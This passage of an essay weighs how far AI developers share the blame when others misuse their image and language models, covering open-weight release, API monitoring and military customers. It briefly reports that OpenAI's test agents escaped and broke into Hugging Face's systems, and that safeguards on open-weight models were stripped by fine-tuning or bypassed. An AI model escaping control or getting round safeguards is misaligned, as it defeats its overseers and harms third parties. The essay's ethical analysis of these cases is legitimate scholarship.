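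That limit suits an ordinary laboratory better than it suits a developer whose model could help with a mass poisoning. A catastrophe can be worth preventing even if its probability is only one in 1,000. The philosopher Heather Douglas applies a wider standard, plausibility, in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* She considers scientists negligent if they don't think about the plausible unintended effects of their work, and reckless if they recognise such effects and do nothing.

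Much of the research on AI hacking agents looks reckless by Douglas's standard. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found that 57% of the papers it surveyed in this field acknowledged that their work could be misused, but only 15% reported concrete countermeasures. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged the problem, 48% reported no countermeasure, not even general advice to defenders. Some of the researchers may have taken precautions without reporting them, and others may have reasonably judged that their prototypes were too weak to need any.

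Happe and colleagues extend dual-use ethics to the makers of AI models and tools. They apply the medical principle of doing no harm and conclude that makers should withhold a tool if it helps malicious users much more than it helps defenders. They also note that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits abuse, while using an existing AI model costs very little. A developer therefore can't count on the practical obstacles that have protected many biologists from the consequences of publishing.

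Someone still has to judge whether the danger outweighs the benefit. Lev and Keren, in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, doubt that scientists can do this well alone, because scientists are prone to bias and have a limited view of the risks and benefits. They argue that a precautionary principle doesn't solve the problem because it gives scientists little guidance. They propose that scientists share the responsibility with others who can make a more complete and impartial assessment. The case for sharing responsibility is at least as strong for an AI company, which stands to earn a great deal from deciding that its own model is safe enough.

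### What developers learn from testing

Leading developers now test their models for dangerous abilities before release and publish many of the results. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and the company did not release the model to the general public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

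These findings are about what a model can do for someone who wants to do harm, and don't identify anyone who does. A gun shop that tests a new rifle and finds that it pierces police body armour learns that the wrong customer could do far more damage, but learns nothing about its customers. Similarly, a test result makes a developer aware of a specific risk without putting it in the position of the trader in Gun Trader. Releasing the model without a suitable precaution would then be reckless, where earlier it might have been only negligent.

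It may seem unfair that a developer is worse off for having checked its model for dangers. Lepora and Goodin's formula shows when this happens. Suppose three developers release equally dangerous models, each with a badness score of 7 and no shared purpose. The other figures are again guesses.

| Developer | Responsibility (RF) | Contribution (CF) | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, finds the danger and adds good safeguards | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
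| Tests, finds the danger and does nothing | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.52 |
| Never tests | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.40 |

A developer is least complicit if it tests its model and acts on the findings, but one that has no intention of acting is less complicit if it doesn't test. Much of this advantage disappears if it skipped the tests for fear of the result, because it is then wilfully blind and its RF should also be about 0.9. Ignorance is also becoming harder to excuse. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a leading developer can hardly claim that it didn't think to check.

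Good safeguards also hinder some harmless users, much as the gun shop's background check turns away innocent buyers. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June 2026, it offered the public Fable 5, a version with extra precautions, which it admitted were imperfect, according to *Behold Mythos!* In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went to a weaker model instead. This hindered biologists with harmless questions. Since Anthropic knew from its tests what the stronger model could do, it had a good reason to impose some restrictions of this kind, though perhaps not such broad ones.

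A developer that discovers a danger and hides it knows as much as one that publishes it. *Operational Agency* argues that a company can't plead ignorance of risks identified in its own system's logs. Publication mainly makes the knowledge easier to prove. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses placing independent assessors inside AI companies, lists legal and reputational risk among the reasons for keeping findings private, but warns that private findings contribute much less to outside scrutiny. If courts and critics treated each published finding as an admission of guilt, developers would have good reason to publish fewer of them.

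Publishing a finding can also reduce the harm, because defenders learn what to prepare for and people who build on the model learn what they are getting. Criminals may also learn which model to choose, so a developer should sometimes leave out the details. In a companion case to Gun Trader, Kaiserman imagines a woman who hands a man a gun, assures him that it holds blanks, and encourages him to frighten someone by firing it at them. The woman knows that the bullets are live, and Kaiserman considers her more blameworthy than the man who shoots. The developer in case 3 would be in a similar but less serious position if it had found that ordinary fine-tuning weakens its model's medical advice but had told fine-tuners that the safeguards would last. Publishing the finding would have given the hobbyist and the company behind the app a chance to check, and less excuse if they didn't.

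## Publishing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can act on what it knows about the dangers only before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a language model with strong hacking skills, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The company's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, and Z.ai could not recall any copies if it now discovered something alarming about the model.

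A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it can be worth waiting to learn how people will use the model. Suppose a release would do 8 units of good, with a 10% chance that people will abuse the model badly enough to do 100 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 8 − 10 = −2. Suppose also that a harmless trial behind an API would reveal whether people will abuse the model this badly, but that the delay would reduce the benefit to 7 units. The developer could then publish only if the trial ruled out such abuse, and the expected value would be 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. A real trial would be less informative, because API customers can't retrain the model as freely as people who have the weights.

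The developer also can't choose its users. The gun shop with a background check could turn away some buyers, but published weights are available to everyone. Any precaution therefore has to be in the model itself, where further training may undo it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that when OpenAI researchers retrained the open-weight model gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and it kept its abilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since the release. In July 2026, the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their uploaders advertised as free of guardrails. A developer that relies on trained refusals alone knows that some users will remove them.

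### Downloadable deepfake models

Many models for making images like those in case 1 have been shared publicly. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for fine-tuned models built to make realistic images of identifiable people. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they collected all 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Some of the targets were hardly celebrities, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 targeted women.

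The researchers then took 15,349 derivatives of two families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, and labelled each by hand from its name and description. About 2,080 were deepfake models, and 96% of these targeted women.

These figures are counts of tools, so they don't show how many people were harmed. Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, for ethical reasons, and one download might lead to thousands of images or none. Not every deepfake is sexual, either. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai bans suggestive images of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. The study also missed every model that people kept private, like the stranger's in case 1.

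The study offers some evidence on whether one more release makes a difference. The company Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, when people had been uploading models of celebrities to Civitai for nearly two years. The number of new deepfake models jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December, whereas it should have stayed about the same if Flux had merely replaced older tools. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the rise, since cheap fine-tuning was spreading anyway. But 29% of the Flux derivatives in the sample were deepfake models, against 7% for Stable Diffusion, so Flux seems to have attracted this use.

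Deepfake models accounted for 21% of downloads of Flux derivatives on Civitai, but only 3% on Hugging Face. A company that publishes a similar image model today can't compare itself to a knife maker who knows that one customer in many thousands will stab somebody, because the company can expect misuse to be far more common.

### Crime and hacking

Evidence about crime is harder to interpret, because it is often unclear which model the criminals used or where it ran. In July 2026 hackers used AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. Over four days the agents mapped 21 systems, cracked 85 accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The attack is weak evidence against publishing weights, because the hackers built their system from open-source agents, which can run on a closed model as easily as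 on an open-weight one.

In one case where the model is known, Google caught APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using PROMPTSTEAL, a program that poses as an image generator while it steals documents. PROMPTSTEAL gets its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, but it reaches the model through Hugging Face's API. So somebody other than the hackers was running the model and could in principle have noticed and blocked the requests.

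Many criminals don't need open weights. When ThreatDown's researchers traced the infrastructure behind some of the most active criminal AI tools, they found that the tools ran on models rented from mainstream providers. Criminals could turn to open weights if those providers get better at catching them. They may also use other people's copies of open models. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* covers a 293-day study by two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, of thousands of open models that people run themselves. The study found that hackers could easily take over the computers and use the models for spam or phishing. This finding is about opportunity rather than crimes committed, and the person who downloaded the model would be one of the victims.

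There is much stronger evidence that GLM-5.3 could be used to cause harm than that it has been. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts those two models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

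The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit such a page. But a month or two is a short time to judge a release that nobody can reverse.

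### Precautions before release

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways in which a malicious person could feasibly modify a model. OpenAI's researchers therefore took the role of an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

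The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the internal biology tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or in hacking.

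Such a test reduces blame only if a bad result would have changed the release. OpenAI had defined its threshold beforehand, which counts in its favour. Özcan and colleagues object that the company applied its own framework without outside oversight, and that comparing a model with others already available sets a standard that shifts as new models come out. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. OpenAI is less to blame than a company that didn't test. But its test covered only biology and hacking, so it doesn't reduce any blame OpenAI bears for fraud or harassment.

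Filtering the training data is more promising in principle, because it keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model instead of teaching the model to withhold it, which leaves less for a fine-tuner to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. OpenAI had less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did roughly as well at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had those cuts. The researchers took some reassurance from this, since an attacker who restored the missing data might not gain much either.

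Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what the contributor could expect at the time. By that standard, OpenAI deserves credit for a filter it reasonably thought would work, but it would deserve less for relying on the same filter again.

Z.ai's precaution was its two-week delay, during which selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled conditions. The partners may have fixed some flaws. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German technology site, concludes that outsiders can't tell what the delay achieved, and Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that the safeguards were still weak afterwards. Z.ai had also helped to create the danger. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, and the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. The model scored 54.4% on one test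 of exploitation, up from 24.4% for the previous version. Unless the partners used the two weeks very well, the delay did little to reduce the risk, though it shows that Z.ai understood it.

### Licences

A developer can also forbid harmful uses in its licence, but Z.ai made little attempt to do so. KIberblick reports that the GLM-5.3 licence lets anyone use, copy, change, fine-tune and sell the model. Its one unusual condition is that companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a safety review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. This applies to a few giant hosting companies, which Z.ai could at least identify and sue, but not to a lone hacker.

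Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, cites allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes anyway, as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. A developer can't sue people for breaking its licence unless it can find out who they are.

Sites that host derivatives are in a better position, because they can delete a file. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the explicit consent of the people it depicts, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai's ban on suggestive images of real people applies to the pictures that advertise a model, so a model made for sexual deepfakes can stay up if its sample pictures are not suggestive. But the sites can enforce their rules when they try. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making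 child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for realistic images of children.

A licence that forbids sexual deepfakes won't stop the stranger in case 1, but a hosting site might remove derivative models that break the licence if the developer reported them. A developer that never looks for such models or asks a site to remove them has done little more than state its disapproval.

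### The case for publishing

AISI warns that publishing a dangerous model creates a persistent and irreversible risk, but it also describes benefits that closed models can't easily match. People can run an open-weight model without sending data to the provider, and nobody can alter or withdraw the version they depend on. Researchers can examine the weights directly, as one of AISI's teams does. Open models are often cheaper too. In AISI's simulated attacks, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. *Beyond the Binary* concedes that evidence of wider economic benefits is limited and infers them mainly from studies of open-source software and open science.

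Publishing weights also keeps a few companies from deciding what everyone else may do with AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on leading American models stopped them from helping, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Without such a model, Hugging Face would have had to ask OpenAI or its competitors for permission to use their models to investigate the break-in.

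For Lepora and Goodin, benefits like these justify a contribution to harm only if no safer alternative would provide them. Without publishing the weights, a developer can offer an API at a low price and give selected researchers access to the weights. But an API can't give users privacy or independence from the provider, so these are the strongest reasons to publish. They matter more to a hospital or a small country's government than to most people who want to generate images.

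### The case for holding back

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more advanced models would face stricter conditions before release, and in high-stakes fields only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights. Someone would have to decide who is trustworthy, which would restore some of the power that publishing takes away. A leak also becomes more likely as more people hold the weights.

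Restricting access temporarily can still do a great deal of good when defenders can use the time. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations first, and Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. A model that can exploit a flaw poses little threat once everyone has installed the fix.

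Sexual deepfakes have no equivalent of a software fix. Six months' warning of a better image model would not protect a woman whose photographs are already online. A delay would help the people in case 1 only if the developer used the time to change the model, or learned something that persuaded it to keep the weights private.

### A verdict on case 1

The theories reach different judgements on the developer whose image model the stranger fine-tuned.

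| Theory | Judgement on the developer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lepora and Goodin | Complicit, to a small degree | It knew the general risk and supplied the means |
| Gardner | Complicit | The stranger used its model, whatever rivals offered |
| Kaiserman | Responsible for a small share | Other models were easy to find |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabled the harm | It should have given up something to prevent it |
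| Blomberg | Responsible, but not fully to blame | It was careless and did not want the images made |
| Hart and Honoré | Did not cause the harm | The stranger chose freely |
| Kutz | Probably not complicit | It had no intention of taking part |

Hart and Honoré's principle leaves room for accomplices, so it conflicts with the other theories less than it appears to in the table. Kutz's disagreement is more serious, because on his view the developer would not be complicit no matter what it knew. The example of the doctor who sold the sleeping drug makes that hard to accept.

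Gardner and Kaiserman disagree about the other models the stranger might have used. The many celebrity models on Civitai are not much of an excuse here, since the stranger wanted pictures of people he knew and had to fine-tune a model himself. For Kaiserman, the developer's share depends on how much easier this model made the task than the alternatives would have. The share is small if the model was no better than several others, and much larger if it was as attractive to deepfake makers as Flux seems to have been.

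Lepora and Goodin's formula can account for what the developer did before release. Under the earlier guesses, its blame was 0.84. Suppose it also tested the model with photographs of consenting volunteers, found that a beginner could do what the stranger did, and published anyway. Its responsibility might then rise to 0.9 and its blame to 1.26. If it had instead responded to this finding by leaving nude images out of the training data, and this had cut its contribution to 0.05, its blame would have been about 0.32.

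The developer is best judged mildly complicit, because it published the model with only a safeguard that further training could remove. This was reckless rather than negligent, since the abuse was well documented. Leaving nude images out of the training data would have deprived some artists and medical illustrators of a useful tool, but that loss is modest and worth accepting to make the abuse harder. If the developer had left those images out, checked that the ability to generate nudity was hard to restore, and asked hosting sites to take down deepfake versions, it would bear little blame even if the stranger had succeeded.

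That verdict assumes that such a precaution would work. If a beginner could easily restore the ability whatever the developer left out, the developer would have to choose between publishing a model that is easy to abuse and keeping it behind an API. Publishing would be defensible if the model were no better than those already public, because it would add little to what the stranger could already do. If the model were much better, the developer should keep the weights private, since most designers can do their work through an API and the people in the pictures would have no way to protect themselves.

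## Selling access through an API

A developer that sells access through an API can correct some of its mistakes, because it can stop serving a customer at any time. The developer in case 1 had the excuse that it could do nothing about the stranger once he had the weights. The developer in case 2 doesn't have that excuse, because it can decide on any day to stop serving the harassment firm.

### From sign-up to suspension

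Developers usually sign up for API access through a web form. In 2026 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested how carefully the big providers vet new developers. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers intended to build and whether it was for children. PIRG was still able to use Anthropic's platform, and then built a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear on it and on Google's and OpenAI's, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*.

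The customer also accepts a usage policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses. Google's terms rule out services aimed at people under 18, but PIRG found five toys on sale that were advertised as running on Google's models, and more than 20 advertised as running on OpenAI's. Some of these claims may be false, since a few toymakers misspelled the names of the AI products. Anthropic has extra rules for products that minors will use, but developers who signed up as individuals never saw them.

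A policy has little effect unless the provider can tell when someone breaks it. OpenAI says it runs classifiers on its API traffic to catch harm to minors, but it can't always tell who its customers are. When reporters asked about a toy made by Alilo, OpenAI had to investigate whether the company was using its API, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

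A provider that finds a breach can warn the customer, limit its use, suspend it or close the account. The right choice depends on whether the customer is careless or malicious. A careless company can respond to a warning by fixing its product, but a harasser mostly learns to reword his requests.

### The talking bear

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November 2025 PIRG reported that the bear had told the group's testers how to find and light matches and had talked in detail about sex. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for violating its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy then stopped selling all its toys and promised a safety audit of the whole range.

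Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month. Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the models that owners could choose for it, which suggested that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. AFP, however, reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI never disclosed the terms of the suspension, so it is hard to judge whether FoloToy had met them or had changed supplier.

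OpenAI acted quickly once PIRG had published its findings, but it had been handling the bear's conversations all along. A classifier might easily have missed the problem, because a question about where to find matches looks harmless unless the provider knows that a child is asking. OpenAI should have used its sign-up form to find that out. PIRG welcomed the suspension but complained that AI toys were still practically unregulated. An advocate at Fairplay, a child-protection group, wanted AI companies to keep their models out of children's products altogether. OpenAI answered that it holds all developers to strict rules about minors. The critics are right at least about the form, since a provider can easily add one question about the intended users.

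### Each day of service

An API provider keeps helping its customer after the sale, whereas a gun shop's contribution ends when the buyer leaves. The provider is more like a taxi driver who learns halfway through a journey that her passenger is going to rob someone. She did nothing wrong by picking him up, but she knowingly helps him with every further mile. Similarly, a provider's complicity can grow with each request it serves after learning that a customer is using the model to cause harm, even long after an innocent sale.

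A provider that leaves an account open for a customer who uses its model to harass people is still supplying the harassment, because the provider's computers write a new message each time the customer sends a request. The provider might reply that it is only allowing harm by failing to close the account, which would be plausible if the account were merely a name in a database.

Suppose the firm in case 2 harasses ten new people a day for 50 days. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, the badness of the wrong and the developer's contribution stay at the earlier guesses of 5 and 0.5. Only the developer's responsibility (RF) changes, as the developer learns more.

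| Days | What the developer knows | New victims | RF | Blame for each victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The signs are in the logs, but nobody has looked | 100 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 11–20 | A classifier has flagged the account for review | 100 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| 21–50 | An employee has read the logs | 300 | 1 | 2.5 |

Reading the logs makes the developer more to blame for the next 300 people the firm harasses, but not for the 200 it has already harassed. The developer could have refused to help harass those 300 by closing one account. The figure of 0.5 for the contribution already allows for the chance that the firm would have gone to a competitor. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox*, on an internet provider that kept serving known copyright infringers, suggests that the law may be more lenient than this.

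### Whether to look

The table also shows why a developer might prefer not to monitor its customers. Monitoring gives it the knowledge that makes it complicit. If nobody read the logs and no classifier checked them, the developer could plead ignorance and its blame would stay at 1.25 for each victim, although the same 500 people would suffer.

Monitoring is a burden mainly for a provider that would rather keep the customer than act on what it finds. A provider that closes the account as soon as an employee reads the logs never reaches the third row.

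A provider that avoids reading its logs because it suspects what is in them is wilfully blind, and deserves about as much blame as if it had read them. If a customer's victim complains and a manager tells the staff not to look at that customer's account, the manager's ignorance is no excuse. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a provider that decided, before it had any customers to suspect, never to keep logs.

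Such a provider has a duty to look. Lepora and Goodin's standard for ignorance supports this duty, because an API provider could easily find out a lot. In case 2, each victim sees only the messages addressed to her, but the provider can see that one customer is sending hundreds of variations on the same insult to dozens of people, and it earns money from every message. The provider is the party best able to notice the pattern, so it would be odd if it had no obligation to try.

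The main objection to a duty to look is that looking invades people's privacy. API traffic may include patients' questions, drafts of legal advice and the private messages of people who have never heard of the provider. Nearly all of these people have done nothing wrong. If 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers run harassment tools, employees who read everyone's logs would intrude on 999 innocent customers for every harasser.

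A classifier can reduce the intrusion considerably. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are harassers, and the classifier flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. Employees would then read the logs of 90 harassers and 999 innocent customers, or about 11 innocent customers for each harasser, but would miss ten harassers. They could intrude even less by starting with the flagged passages. Some customers will dislike even an automatic scan, and a few, such as hospitals, may have good reason to insist on a contract without one. Privacy is a good reason to limit monitoring, but it doesn't justify knowing nothing about these customers, since the provider can still ask what they are building, check that they are who they say they are, and take complaints seriously.

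### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had switched off certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The case mostly concerned storage rather than an AI model, but a cloud company is in much the same position as an API provider.

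Smith stressed that Microsoft had not opened any of the ministry's content, because it had promised its customers privacy. The reviewers instead used the company's records, including accounts, internal documents and emails. These supported parts of the newspaper's story, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith also thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy promises.

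The review shows that a provider can investigate a customer without reading its data. It also weakens Microsoft's excuse for not acting sooner, because at least some of the evidence was in the company's own records. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, by the Quaker campaign group AFSC, describes the decision as a reversal of what Microsoft had said a few months earlier.

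Fifty days passed between the article and the cut-off. Microsoft had a specific warning from 6 August, so each further day of service needed a better justification than the days before it. Still, an accusation from unnamed sources isn't proof, and a company that dropped customers whenever a newspaper criticised them would be an unreliable supplier. The delay also made the cut-off less effective, because Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to *Guardian* reporting that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces.

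The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called Microsoft's decision a positive step and criticised Amazon for not even acknowledging EFF's request for information. Other groups thought Microsoft had done too little. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including some for military purposes. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025), with Amnesty and others, published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli authorities. Smith had written that the decision did not affect Microsoft's work on protecting Israel and other countries in the region from cyberattacks. That distinction is reasonable if the other services don't help with the abuses, but it is difficult for Microsoft to be sure because it has promised not to look at customers' content.

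### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Microsoft and OpenAI were responding to harm that others had already reported, but Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, concerned what the Department might do later. Department staff and contractors used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security work. Anthropic's terms forbade them to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

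According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't read the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down after delivering it. The two limits on use existed only in the contract. In that respect, the arrangement was more like giving the weights to one known customer than selling access through an ordinary API. To avoid contributing to either restricted use, Anthropic had to settle the terms before it supplied a model.

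In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that today's models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also warned that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life.

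On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. The company refused on 26 February. At the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which he did formally on 3 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the Department found a replacement.

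In a smaller incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports said that Anthropic had raised the matter with Palantir, a defence software company, and that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. A senior official nevertheless cited the question as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If customers treat such questions as threats, suppliers will ask fewer of them and know less about what they are contributing to.

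Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Department's spokesman said the Department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses. If so, the limits would have made little practical difference to the Department, though it might still object to a supplier setting them. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT supported Anthropic in their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026). Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google also supported it, in a brief that appears in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

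Courts have disagreed too, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought the Department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing work the Department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels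 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Policing lawful customers

The Department's case reflects a general objection that private companies should not police customers who obey the law. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues on democratic grounds that decisions about war should rest with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology creates a danger even if it means no harm.

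Companies also ban customers by mistake. There are only a few leading developers, so a customer they all refuse may be unable to get a comparable model anywhere. That gives these developers a power that a single printer or caterer who turns down a job doesn't have.

Helping with a lawful use can still be wrong, since plenty of cruelty is legal. Refusing to take part is also different from policing. Smith told Microsoft's employees that the company "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides for itself what to offer. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier, and suppliers ought to be equally free to turn down a customer.

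The objection is much stronger against a supplier that interferes without warning. An army can't plan around a model that might stop working during an operation because somebody at the company disapproves. Anthropic's two limits were in the contract from the beginning, and it could not switch Claude off. As the appeals court pointed out, Anthropic could still change Claude's behaviour in each new version, but the Department tests new versions before using them and could have kept the old one while it looked for a replacement. A supplier can fairly set narrow conditions in advance, explain them, and give a customer with legitimate work time to leave. It should have strong evidence of a serious wrong before doing anything more abrupt.

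### A verdict on case 2

The harassment firm has no legitimate work to protect. It may claim that many of its insults are lawful, and in some places it may be right, but the developer doesn't need a court's permission to stop generating them. The firm doesn't deserve a warning or a notice period either.

The developer's complicity depends mostly on why it didn't know about the misuse, or how it found out. If it runs a decent classifier and an employee examines each flagged account within a day or so, it bears little blame for what the firm did before that. In the example, it would have closed the account on day 11, after about 110 victims instead of 500. If a warning about threats to named people waits for weeks because the developer employs too few reviewers, the developer is reckless and moderately complicit. So is a developer that never looks, since it knows that people use models for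 harassment and could easily check.

A developer that keeps the account open after an employee has read the logs is seriously complicit. It knows who the wrongdoer is, what he is doing and that its own model is writing the messages, and it would lose very little by stopping. It is more to blame than the developer in case 1, which never knew of the stranger and could not have stopped him. Even Kutz, who thinks complicity requires an intention to take part, might hesitate to excuse a company that keeps charging the firm for each message.

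After closing the account, the developer should still preserve the firm's logs before any scheduled deletion, so that victims and the police can find out who sent the messages. It should also watch for the same people opening a new account under another name, because closing one account does little if the firm can return the next day with a different credit card.

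## Fine-tuned models and the division of responsibility along a chain

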